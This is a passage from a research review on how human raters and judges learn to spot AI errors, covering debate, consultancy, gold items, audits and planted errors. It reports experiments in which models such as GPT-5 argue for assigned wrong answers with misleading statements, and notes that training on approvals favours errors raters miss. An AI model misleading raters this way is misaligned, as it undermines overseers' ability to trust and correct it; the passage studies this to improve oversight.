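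Newer AI advisers may give people fewer signs that they are arguing for a wrong answer. GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded that the other answer was correct, mostly when it was arguing for a wrong one. On one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, it conceded in more than half of the conversations where it had to defend the wrong answer. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, although part of the improvement came from dropping the questions whose wrong answers were hardest to defend, including the sourdough question. When arguing for wrong answers, GPT-5 also made misleading statements in more of its conversations than GPT-4.5 did (84% against 66%).

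### Mistakes or deception

Feedback gave students a fairly accurate idea of how often their adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, they rated the frequency of its errors at 3.0 out of 7 when it had always been right, 4.6 when it had been right half the time and 5.6 when it had always been wrong. They were much less clear about why it was wrong. The always-wrong adviser was following instructions to argue for wrong answers, but students rated this explanation only slightly more likely on average (5.9) than the explanation that it had made errors (5.7).

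How a rater should respond to a model's error depends on what caused it. If the model recalled facts incorrectly, its quotations may still be a fair selection from the source, and checking a few figures may be enough. If it selected evidence to support a wrong answer, the figures may all be correct, so the rater needs to look for what it omitted.

The survey also shows that what people say about a source can differ from what they do. Students with feedback followed the always-wrong adviser 61% of the time, but when asked afterward how likely they would be to follow its recommendations in a real situation, they gave it only 2.5 out of 7. A developer who asked raters whether audits had made them more careful could therefore overestimate how much their ratings had changed.

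### How a rater's position differs

The first three experiments used students at one American university, and none of the four paid participants more for correct answers. Raters who are paid for accuracy might learn more. Raters might also vary in how well they resist bad arguments, and subject knowledge may not be the best predictor. Participants who said they had studied physics, logic or probability gave better initial answers but were no harder to persuade. Only 3% of the self-ratings were at the advanced level, however, so this result is weak evidence about experts. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

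The final test came minutes after the fourth correction, so the experiments can't show whether the new caution would have lasted a week. The adviser also had a fixed assignment. It could refer back to earlier conversations with the same person, but unlike a model trained on approval, it wasn't rewarded for finding out which arguments worked.

Perhaps the most important difference is that students saw the correct answer every time, even when they rejected the adviser's. In the second experiment, students who resisted false advice but were never told they were right kept trusting the adviser. One-sided feedback could leave the most perceptive raters in the same position, because they would approve fewer wrong answers and so learn of fewer errors.

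### Judges who saw the correct answer every time

Judges in another set of experiments had far more practice, stronger incentives and better tools. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, mostly members of a university debate team, who took turns as experts and judges. The judge had to answer a hard question about a science-fiction story without reading the story. In a set-up called consultancy, one expert who had read it argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. The expert could quote short passages, which software marked as genuine for the judge. The judge could ask questions for as many rounds as they liked, though more rounds slightly lowered their score.

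Michael and colleagues showed everyone the correct answer at the end of each session to help judges adjust their strategy after mistakes. Judges were still right in only 74% of 96 consultancies with human experts. When the expert argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. In debates, where a second expert argued for the other answer, judges were right 84% of the time.

The judges' confidence was a bigger problem than their accuracy. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Judges of human consultancies were right nearly three quarters of the time but averaged −1.24, and the extra rounds account for at most about 0.2 of that. They did no better than someone who said 50% at the start and stopped, which would have scored −1, because they were sometimes very sure of a wrong answer. A judge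 who was right 74% of the time and always gave their chosen answer a probability of 74% would have scored about −0.83 before the deduction for extra rounds.

These results do not show that feedback failed, because all the judges received it and might have done worse without it. The 74% is an average over all sessions, so it doesn't show whether they improved over time. However, judges who had taken part since data collection began in February 2023 already had months of experience with debates when consultancies were added in June.

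Judges knew from the beginning that a consultant was as likely to be wrong as right. They could therefore learn little from feedback about how much to trust consultants in general, and any benefit had to come from getting better at telling when a consultant was wrong. The group also met regularly to review sessions that had gone wrong, and the resulting advice was mostly about getting more evidence. Judges learned to ask for longer versions of particular quotations and for passages from parts of the story that the consultant hadn't mentioned. They also learned to describe how the other answer might be true and make the consultant disprove it.

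In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had been unable to get the key evidence from a dishonest expert. Telling judges afterwards that they were wrong doesn't give them the missing passage, and the key passage in the next story will be different. In a debate, the opponent can supply the passage before the judge decides. Raters who see only the quotations a model selects have the same problem as judges in a consultancy. Giving them the source or an argument for the other side may help more than asking them to be more careful.

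How much a debate opponent helps the judge depends on the opponent's skill. When GPT-4 played the experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. As a consultant, GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers, and judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). A judge who practised only on GPT-4 could have become overconfident in their ability to catch a dishonest consultant.

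Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested stronger AI experts on questions from the same collection. Their system generated 16 versions of an argument, and a language model picked the one most likely to persuade. Human judges were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% of the time in consultancies. The researchers trained 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. They avoided using the correct answers to select judges, so a developer without ground truth could choose raters in the same way.

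The difference between 78% and 74% doesn't measure the effect of feedback, because the two studies used different experts, judges and formats, and both compared debate with consultancy, not judges who received feedback with judges who didn't. Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were, using language models as judges. The judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. A rater who judges a single model's arguments is in the same position as a judge in consultancy, so feedback would have to improve their judgment faster than the model's persuasiveness grows.

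## Studies of how people learn where an AI system errs

People who know which kinds of question a source gets wrong can avoid some of its bad advice without judging the argument for it. A person's mental model of an AI system's errors is their belief about which inputs the system gets wrong. For example, a rater might believe that a language model misquotes long legal documents but summarises short news stories accurately. If the belief is correct, the rater can check the legal answers carefully and approve the summaries quickly. A rater with no such belief can only raise or lower their trust in all of the model's answers together.

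### A game that rewards knowing where the errors are

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a computer game to study how people learn where an AI system errs. Objects that differed in features such as colour, shape and size passed along an assembly line, and an AI system called Marvin recommended labelling each one "defective" or "not defective". Workers recruited online could accept the recommendation or press a button that computed the correct label. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for computing the label. They saw the result after every choice. The correct labels were random, so workers couldn't learn to recognise defects and could earn more only by learning where Marvin went wrong.

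At these rates, accepting a recommendation pays only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right. In a second study, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), Marvin's accuracy started at exactly 80%. A worker who accepted everything or nothing would therefore break even on average, while one who knew exactly where Marvin erred would average 3.2 cents a round. Workers cannot profit in this game just by trusting Marvin less overall, so a steady profit is evidence that they can tell its correct recommendations from its errors.

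Workers in *Beyond Accuracy* learned with practice, and their average earnings moved closer to the maximum as they played more rounds. Each version of the game had 25 workers, but Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter as likely spam. Some of those excluded may have been trying and failing to learn, so the averages probably overstate how well the typical worker did.

One worker, for example, learned gradually that Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles but still accepted its recommendations on small blue ones. After several more losses, the worker was overriding Marvin on the blue ones too, but then accepted another wrong recommendation on a red one. The worker settled on the full rule, that Marvin was wrong about small circles of any colour, only after about 45 rounds.

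The worker's early rule was too narrow. A rule that was too broad, such as distrusting all small shapes, would have avoided the losses but given up the profit on small squares. A blanket discount is the broadest rule of this kind, because the person treats every input as a likely error.

### Complicated and unpredictable errors

Bansal and colleagues varied the complexity of the errors by making Marvin fail on either one combination of features, such as red squares, or two, such as red squares and small circles. Workers earned more when they had only one combination to learn. They also generally earned less as the number of visible features increased, even if most of those features were unrelated to the errors.

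The number of possible rules helps explain this. If every feature has two values, objects with three features allow 12 rules that combine two feature values, such as "red square", and 66 pairs of such rules. With five features, there are 40 rules and 780 pairs. Each loss eliminates some of these possibilities, but a worker has to remember many losses to narrow down a long list.

Errors can also be partly random. A medical system might be wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure, or only 90% of them. Bansal and colleagues found that people formed better mental models when the errors followed a rule without exceptions. An exception misleads people because it looks like evidence against the rule. A worker who accepts a recommendation about a small circle and happens to earn 4 cents may go back to trusting Marvin on small circles.

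Errors sometimes look random only because the person can't see what causes them. In the game, Marvin had access to features that workers couldn't see, such as an object's contents. A language model's errors may similarly depend on how often a fact appeared in its training data, which a rater can't know. Raters also judge answers with far more than five features, so they are likely to learn more slowly than the workers in the game, who needed dozens of rounds of immediate feedback to learn a two-feature rule.

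### When an update moves the errors

An update to an AI system can suddenly make a person's mental model of it wrong. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, whose cases she no longer checks.

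To test this, the researchers had people play Marvin's game for 150 rounds and raised its accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through. For one group, the remaining errors all fell within the old pattern. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For another group, Marvin made errors outside that pattern. The first group earned more than people whose Marvin never changed, but the second group earned less, even though Marvin had become more accurate. Their earnings dropped after the update, then stabilised as they learned the new pattern.

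This can easily happen with these payments, because five more correct recommendations per hundred are worth at most 15 cents over 75 rounds, while accepting a single wrong one costs 16 cents. The result depends on this large penalty, which the researchers chose to imitate high-stakes work. If a wrong acceptance cost only a cent or two, the extra accuracy would make up for some confusion.

Bansal and colleagues also proposed a measure of how far an update preserves what people have learned. The compatibility score is

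C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right).

Researchers trained pairs of classifiers to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, using 200 examples for the old version and 5,000 for the new one. The new version performed better in all six comparisons, but the compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also got right, ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. A smaller change in training data might cause less disruption.

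A high score doesn't guarantee safety, because it doesn't account for which cases people have stopped checking. In the hospital example, the score would be 0.98 (93 of 95 cases) even if every error of the new system were on a patient the old one had got right. Those errors would still be dangerous, because the doctor trusts the system on all of those patients.

A developer can reduce new errors by adding a penalty during training:

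total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on examples the old version got right).

A larger λ makes the new version keep more of the old version's correct answers. In the researchers' tests, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little, and further gains reduced it more. The method requires ground truth for the training examples, so a developer who has only raters' approvals can't apply it directly.

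Marvin's new errors were harmful even though they weren't aimed at anyone's trust, whereas training on approvals favours the errors that raters miss.

### Wrong beliefs that survive experience

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, planted errors in an AI helper for the strategy game StarCraft II. Participants, who had 50 to 100 hours of experience with the game, defended a base against waves of enemies and could choose when to use the helper. The researchers made it perform badly in about a third of the waves. It stopped attacking and simply walked towards the enemy under certain conditions, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the number of soldiers was odd.

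Participants played first without the helper, then with it, and then with it again after receiving explanations of its behaviour. Druce and colleagues found no evidence that people's mental models or scores improved significantly before the explanations, although everyone could watch the helper succeed or fail. Both improved after the explanations, and some participants learned to lure enemies out of the bottom left quarter so that the helper would work properly.

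Like many of Marvin's errors, this planted error depended on two features. But few players would think to check whether they had an odd or even number of soldiers, especially during a battle. They found other explanations, such as that the helper was "scared of the big enemies". Some dismissed the helper as terrible after a few failures, which is close to a blanket discount. Others understood the correct explanation but rejected it because no human player would fail that way. In the economics experiments described earlier, people who trusted their first answer also learned less from results.

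The explanations in this study came with instruction from an experimenter, who introduced the display, had participants read explanations aloud and discuss them, and showed contrasting examples of good and bad play. The explanations came last, after participants had practised with the helper, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. An earlier version of the game was too complicated for the researchers to cover the helper's behaviour in the hour available. They concluded that a simpler and more consistent AI system may make a better partner than a more capable one.

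### Telling people where the errors are

If auditors have already found an error pattern, a developer can describe it to raters so they don't have to work it out from individual results. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such descriptions with 225 people. Participants classified hotel reviews as real or fake, satellite images by type of landscape, or bird photographs by species. For each task, some worked alone, some saw an AI system's answers, and some saw the answers plus a warning on certain items, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

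Each participant classified 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, two of the five in one difficult group and one of the five in the other. For reviews, the difficult groups were those under 50 words and those with more than three exclamation marks. The AI was 73% accurate overall, but the researchers told participants it was 90% accurate. Only the warnings gave participants any sign that its accuracy was lower.

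In the review and bird tasks, people given warnings were more accurate than people working alone. The 95% confidence intervals for the gain were 6 to 22 percentage points for reviews and 0 to 16 for birds. They were not significantly more accurate overall in either task than people who saw the AI's answers without warnings. There was no significant benefit for satellite images, which people already classified with about 90% accuracy on their own.

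The warnings worked as intended for one difficult group, two species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, because they followed its mistakes. People who also saw the warnings did not do worse. But for reviews, the gain came mainly from the ordinary items, where people with warnings followed the AI more. Knowing where the AI was weak seems to have made them more willing to trust it elsewhere.

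Participants could have gained much more from the review warnings by reversing the AI's answer. Doing this on all ten flagged reviews and accepting the AI's answer on the other 20 would have given them 26 correct answers out of 30, or 87%. Participants who saw warnings stayed below the 73% that the AI scored alone. They may not have realised that they should reverse its answer, or they may have trusted their own reading of the review.

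Among people who saw warnings, accuracy rose over the 30 items by about 0.6 points per review and 0.3 points per bird, so some of them may have needed practice to use the information. Their stated trust in the AI did not differ from that of people who saw no warnings. As with Jones and colleagues' students, what people said about the source poorly predicted how they used it.

A developer who knows the pattern could try to retrain the model instead, though Cabrera and colleagues point out that this is often difficult because fixing one weakness can create another. They suggest issuing new descriptions whenever the model changes, which would also help people whose mental models no longer apply.

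### How people react to surprising errors

People's expectations about AI influence what they learn from its errors. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of another person or an AI system. Those who never learned the true scores thought the AI got 3.0 more questions right per set than they did, and that other people got only 0.8 more. They also expected an AI's ability to vary less from topic to topic than a person's.

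Participants who saw the true scores adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Those sets contain 48 to 72 questions, close to the roughly 70 audits estimated in the theory section for detecting a doubled error rate. Even after all 16 sets, participants who worked with an accurate AI rated it about 0.6 questions per set higher than other participants rated equally accurate people. The greater obstacle for raters may be the assumption that a model is equally good at everything, which would lead them to treat an error about tax law as evidence about the model in general.

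Real AI systems are often uneven, and may fail at tasks that people find easy while succeeding at tasks that people find hard. Researchers call this pattern a jagged frontier. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether failures on easy tasks reduce people's reliance on AI more than failures on hard tasks do. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. The tool failed once, three times or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones.

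Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The researchers set the price at random, and people paid it only if they had bid at least that much, so the best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on complex ones bid 25 cents, but the difference was not statistically significant.

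These bids varied only weakly with the tool's record. If people had expected the tool to succeed as often as it did in the demonstration, and had cared only about the money, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a range of 20 cents instead of 6. But participants had to write their own requests, so their bids also depended on how confident they were in their own skill and how much effort the task took.

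Anthis and colleagues suggest that the alignment and clarity of an error pattern matter. Alignment is how well the pattern matches what a person expected, and clarity is how certain the person can be about where the tool will fail. Failures on simple diagrams were surprising, but they were probably as easy to notice as failures on complex ones. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it still needs to be tested in its own experiment. The average bid measures overall reliance, so it doesn't show whether people learned to avoid the particular diagrams the tool got wrong.

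The difference matters for training. A rater may cope well with a model that fails on easy questions if the rater can easily recognise its failures. Misleading quotations are a problem of clarity because they can look the same as sound ones.

### Why feedback can increase reliance

In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, feedback made students rely more on an adviser that had always been right. Feedback can also increase reliance on a system that is only mostly right. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 800 and 711 people. Participants predicted how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They first made all their predictions alone, then saw an AI system's prediction for each couple and could revise their own.

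The researchers randomly assigned people to receive feedback on the actual outcome after each revision, or no feedback. They also varied interpretability, which is how much people could see of the reasons behind a prediction. Some participants saw a chart of the factors that mattered most to the AI in general, some saw one for the particular couple, and some saw neither. The measure of reliance was the weight of advice:

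weight = (initial prediction − final prediction) / (initial prediction − AI's prediction).

If a person estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and changes to 60%, the weight is 0.5. Changing to 90% instead gives a weight of 1.25, which the researchers call overshooting, and changing to 30% gives −0.25, which they call contradicting the AI.

The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each effect, in standard deviations. A negative effect on error means that people became more accurate.

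| Effect | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on reliance | 0.16 to 0.44 | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| General chart on reliance | 0.01 to 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.26 |
| Chart for the couple on reliance | 0.00 to 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.30 |
| Feedback on error | −0.27 to −0.06 | −0.17 to 0.06 |

Feedback raised reliance in both experiments, while the charts had no dependable effect. Because the intervals for feedback and charts overlap, the evidence that feedback raises reliance is stronger than the evidence that it does so more than the charts. Feedback had a smaller effect on accuracy, which was statistically significant only in the first experiment. The charts did not significantly improve accuracy in either experiment.

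The increase in reliance makes sense, because the AI was right about 79% of the time and was more accurate than the participants on average. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The person and the AI will disagree in about 44% of cases, and the AI will be right in 71% of those. Feedback will therefore usually show the person that the AI was right when they disagreed, which is a good reason to rely on it more.

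The same could happen to a rater who learns about every audit result. In the 1,000-answer example, 86% of the rater's approvals were correct. If the rater had expected fewer to be correct, accurate audits would make them less strict. If they ended up approving everything, they would still judge 80% of answers correctly, but would approve all 200 wrong answers instead of 120. Telling the rater only about false approvals would lower their trust instead, as the theory section showed.

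Ahn and colleagues examined why accuracy improved less than reliance. Feedback raised the share of overshooting from 8.5% to 21.3% and the share of contradicting from 3.2% to 6.6%. When following the AI had made a prediction worse, people with feedback relied on it less for the next one, and their next error tended to be larger. They seem to have treated a single bad outcome as evidence about an unrelated case, even though the AI remained the better predictor.

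The evidence that overshooting did much damage is weaker. People benefited more from the advice as its weight increased to about 2, well past the AI's own prediction, and the benefit declined only beyond that. The accuracy measure helps to explain this, because it was the absolute gap between the prediction and the outcome, which favours extreme answers. If the chance of a second date is 70%, a prediction of 70% gives an average error of 0.42, while a prediction of 100% gives 0.30. Participants' pay depended instead on the squared gap, which is smallest on average for a prediction of 70%. Feedback could therefore have encouraged overconfidence that partly improved scores on the absolute measure.

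### Feedback and explanations in pooled studies

Most studies don't tell participants the correct outcomes, so participants have little chance to learn where the AI errs. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies from an earlier review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. The typical study had one session of about 30 tasks and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 gave outcome feedback, and none compared people who received it with people who didn't.

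Berger and colleagues compared how well people performed when working with AI to the better of two baselines, people alone and AI alone. They expressed the difference as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations. A positive g means the combination beat both. The table gives their estimates with 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability under their statistical model. The model produces each estimate separately, so the columns don't subtract exactly.

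| Studies | With feedback | Without feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| With AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |
| Without AI explanations | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | No clear difference |

The best-supported result is that when people saw explanations but never learned the outcomes, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, the combination may have done better than either alone, but the interval for the difference includes zero. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations direct people's attention to useful features of a case, and that feedback lets them find out when the AI is reliable.

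A rise in g can also come from greater trust alone. If the AI is better than the people, someone who always follows it gets a g of zero. Feedback could therefore raise g from −0.31 to zero just by getting people to stop overriding the AI, as seems to have happened in part in the speed-dating experiments. Only a g above zero would show that people had improved on the AI, and the pooled estimate isn't precise enough to establish that.

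The comparison can't show that feedback caused the difference, because the studies with feedback also differed from the others in other ways. Among those with explanations, people predicted reoffending, judged beer and Amazon reviews, answered law school admission questions, or labelled images. These seven tasks came from five publications, one of which supplied three. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that people and AI tend to do better together when the people alone are more accurate than the AI alone. If researchers who gave feedback also happened to choose tasks where people were more accurate, the same gap would appear even if feedback had no effect. Differences in pay, practice or the number of tasks could have a similar effect.

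Random assignment removes these differences on average. Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned both feedback and explanations, and found no sign that the two worked better together. But their participants had only ten scored predictions to learn from, and the explanations were charts of general factors like attractiveness and shared interests. Such charts might not have helped anyone identify which couples the AI would get wrong, even with many more rounds of feedback.

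## Annotation practice: how rare, late and costly true answers are

In most of the experiments with AI systems, participants saw the correct answer within seconds, because the researchers had chosen tasks whose answers they already knew. Annotation projects, which pay people to label data for training or testing AI systems, have to obtain true answers themselves. How they do this determines how many true answers a rater can receive, how soon, and for which judgments.

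### Five sources of true answers

Many projects use gold items, which are tasks with known answers placed among ordinary ones. Others have an expert re-check a sample of finished ratings, or have an adjudicator settle cases where raters disagree. Researchers also plant errors in outputs so that they know which ones are wrong. Some answers become known later, for example when a forecast comes true or a repaired program crashes.

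| Method | Main cost | When the rater can hear | Does it cover rejections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items | Answering each item once, plus raters' time | At once | Yes, if some items are correct answers |
| Expert re-checking | Expert time for every answer | After the review | Only if the expert samples them |
| Adjudication | Another reviewer for every dispute | After the decision | Yes, where raters disagree |
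| Planted errors | Making and screening the errors | At once | Only if sound answers are mixed in |
| Real outcomes | Mostly waiting | When the event happens | Often not |

Adjudication works badly against persuasive wrong answers, because the adjudicator only sees answers that raters disagree about. If each of two raters independently has a 90% chance of approving a persuasive wrong answer, they disagree about it 18% of the time, but 81% of the time they both approve it and it never reaches the adjudicator.

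Real outcomes are also incomplete, because nobody installs a program that a rater rejected or learns whether it would have worked. A result that arrives after six months may describe a model the developer has already replaced. Some model-training experiments avoid the wait by simulating outcomes.

### How often projects check, and what it costs

Published projects with simple tasks check raters often. In *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021), crowd workers judged references in Wikidata, an open database. Each task contained six references, including two gold items that the researchers had answered by hand. In a 2010 search-engine study, workers had to pass 20 training items and then received five more for every 20 ordinary items.

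If one in every five tasks is a gold item, a rater who works at the pace of Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers would receive 70 results in about 14 hours. With audits of 2% of approvals, the same rater would need about 170 hours. But raters spend as long on a gold item as on any other task, so adding one for every four ordinary tasks increases the work by a quarter.

Projects also run out of gold items. The Wikidata researchers set aside 45 of the 385 references in each language, so anyone who completed 23 tasks in one language would see at least one gold reference twice. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that workers notice repeated gold questions and flag them. If a rater recognises an item and answers it from memory, the result shows little about how they judge new answers.

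Hard questions cost far more to check. FrontierMath is a benchmark, or standard test set, of original mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and that the hardest take days. At an assumed $100 an hour, a three-hour check costs $300, and 70 such checks cost $21,000. A crowd worker's three-minute judgment, at an assumed $15 an hour, costs 75 cents.

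Long answers are slow to label even when each claim is simple. Jain and colleagues set the reference label for each sentence by a majority vote of three specially trained raters, so a 20-sentence answer would need 60 ratings. Their ordinary raters completed 13 to 25 ratings an hour, depending on the experiment. If the trained raters worked at a similar pace, those 60 ratings would take 2.4 to 4.6 hours.

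An auditor who only wants to know whether an answer contains an error can stop at the first false sentence, but has to check every sentence to confirm that the answer is correct. Confirming a correct approval therefore costs more than exposing a false one, which gives developers a financial reason to report only false approvals.

### Training raters with gold items

In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) tested how the mix of answers among gold items affects what people learn from them. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website sorted an online shop's search results into four categories, such as "Matching" and "Not Matching". A phone case returned for the search "iphone", for example, was "Not Matching". Workers who got a gold item wrong immediately saw the right answer and the reason for it. Workers who made too many mistakes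 received a warning, and then the software blocked them.

Le and colleagues randomly assigned workers to five groups whose training items ranged from 8% to 84% "Not Matching", then tested them on results that were 83% "Not Matching". Average individual accuracy rose steadily from 69% to 79% as the training mix came closer to the test mix, evidently because workers had learned which answer to expect. Answering "Not Matching" every time would have been 83% accurate, which is better than even the best group's average.

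The pattern changed when the researchers combined several workers' answers by majority vote. The most accurate group, at 88%, had trained on items that were 47% "Not Matching" and 45% "Matching". The group whose training mix matched the test reached 85%, probably because a lopsided mix biases workers towards the same answer, and voting can't remove an error they share.

Only 17 to 37 workers in each group passed the training, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. All the groups received corrections, so the experiment can't show how much the corrections helped. The task has also changed since 2010. Le and colleagues paid 20 cents for 25 judgments about short product listings, whereas a rater today may have to check a long answer that includes arguments for its conclusion.

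Training raters on known false approvals can make them stricter without making them better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, if wrong answers are more common in the training than in ordinary work. Suppose half of the gold items are wrong answers, but only 20% of ordinary answers are. In the signal-detection version of the 1,000-answer example, a rater who used the best cut-off for the gold items in ordinary work would approve 557 of the 800 correct answers and 61 of the 200 wrong ones. They would be right 70% of the time, compared with 82% if they used the best cut-off for the ordinary mix. A developer who needs many wrong answers for practice could reduce this problem by telling raters how common errors are in ordinary work.

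Software can supply more practice material. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* cites research in which a program generated gold items, allowing a larger share of gold at no extra cost. A program could, for instance, change a date in a verified answer or cut a quotation short. It could also pair each altered answer with a sound version that offers the same kind of support. However, raters might learn to recognise the program's alterations instead of the errors that models make.

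Gold items can also make raters more careful without teaching them anything. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a company that pays a bonus to annotators who pass a test based on n gold items. An annotator who knows about the test will put in just enough effort to pass. A longer test measures effort more precisely, but this also lets annotators aim closer to the pass mark. As a result, the company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks only in proportion to

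1/√(n log n).

Raising n from 25 to 100 cuts this quantity by a factor of about 2.4. In an ordinary statistical test, where the annotator's effort doesn't depend on the test, the corresponding uncertainty would shrink exponentially.

In the model, poor ratings result from low effort, which may not be the main problem in fact-checking. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. On the sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident, unaided raters were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If raters are already trying and still can't recognise the errors, they need better information more than stronger incentives.

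Practice may also improve accuracy. Between the first and third waves of Jain and colleagues' experiments, the individual accuracy of unaided raters rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, which the researchers attribute to experience with the task. A developer who saw a similar rise after introducing audits could credit the audits for a gain that came from practice. To measure the audits' effect, the developer would need a comparison group that did the same work without receiving the audit results.

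### Planted errors in the assessment of teaching videos

A small study of teaching videos shows how researchers plant errors and decide on the right answers. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether people with teaching experience would notice mistakes in an AI system's assessments. Twelve raters watched 12 videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, including factual accuracy and pacing. For each of the 120 combinations of video and quality, they then saw the AI's score and written reasons, said how far they agreed, and could change their own score.

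The researchers altered 34 of the AI's scores by at least two points. They later set aside eight of these as invalid, which left nine scores that were too generous and 17 that were too harsh. They told raters that the assistant could be wrong, but did not tell them about the planted errors.

Raters agreed less with the planted errors than with the AI's accurate scores (2.73 against 3.85 on a five-point scale), and their ratings distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.77. The researchers counted a rating of 1 or 2 as an objection. By that measure, raters objected to 44% of planted errors and 10% of accurate scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

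Raters seldom acted on their doubts. They changed their own scores in 21% of cases after seeing a planted error and in 17% after seeing an accurate score. This is partly reasonable, since someone who thinks the AI is wrong has no need to change a score they already believe. A developer therefore couldn't tell from the final scores alone whether a rater had noticed an error.

One researcher set the answer key after reviewing the raters' first scores, their discussion and the AI's comments, so the key was not independent of the AI being tested. The AI's average error was 0.55 points when measured against the key, but 0.85 against a consensus of the raters' first scores. AI assistance appeared to reduce raters' average error by 0.14 points when measured against the key, and by 0.05 to 0.10 points against references that excluded the AI.

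But the raters' consensus was not always right either. In one video about meiosis, a form of cell division, the narrator said that DNA replication happens during Prophase I, when it actually happens before that stage. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI had identified the mistake, so an adjudicator who ignored it would probably have recorded the wrong answer. Relying on the AI too readily, however, would have introduced its errors into the key.

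Dong and colleagues did not plant errors that raters could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video. This was fair to the raters, but it excluded the kind of error that had fooled all 12 of them. The 44% catch rate is therefore weak evidence of how often they would notice mistakes like the one about meiosis.

### Do known errors resemble persuasive ones?

The planted errors also arose differently from ordinary ones. Dong and colleagues describe replacing the AI's scores. If the written reasons stayed the same, some would have contradicted the new score, giving raters a clue that the AI's own errors would not. Six of the 86 scores that the researchers left alone were more than a point away from the key. The analysis of error detection excluded them, so it covers only planted errors.

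Planted errors can make raters' suspicions look more reliable than they are. The detection analysis compared 26 planted errors with 80 accurate scores. At the catch and false-alarm rates above, about 59% of raters' objections were justified. If the only errors had been the AI's own six, and they had been equally easy to catch, about 25% would have been justified.

Planted errors are also likely to be easier to spot than errors made by a model trained on approval, since nothing has selected them for winning approval. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that gold items should resemble ordinary work. They gave 90 annotators either realistic gold questions or questions containing an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The gap in performance on ordinary questions between annotators who passed these checks and those who failed was larger with the realistic questions, so these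 were better at identifying careful annotators. The experiment did not test whether either kind of question improved annotators' judgment.

A developer could get more realistic gold items from its own audits. If an auditor finds that a rater approved a wrong answer, other raters can later judge the same answer and get immediate feedback. If 100 raters learn from a $300 check, it costs $3 per rater. The developer would need to include correct answers with similar quotations and find new items after each round of retraining.

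### Errors in the answer key

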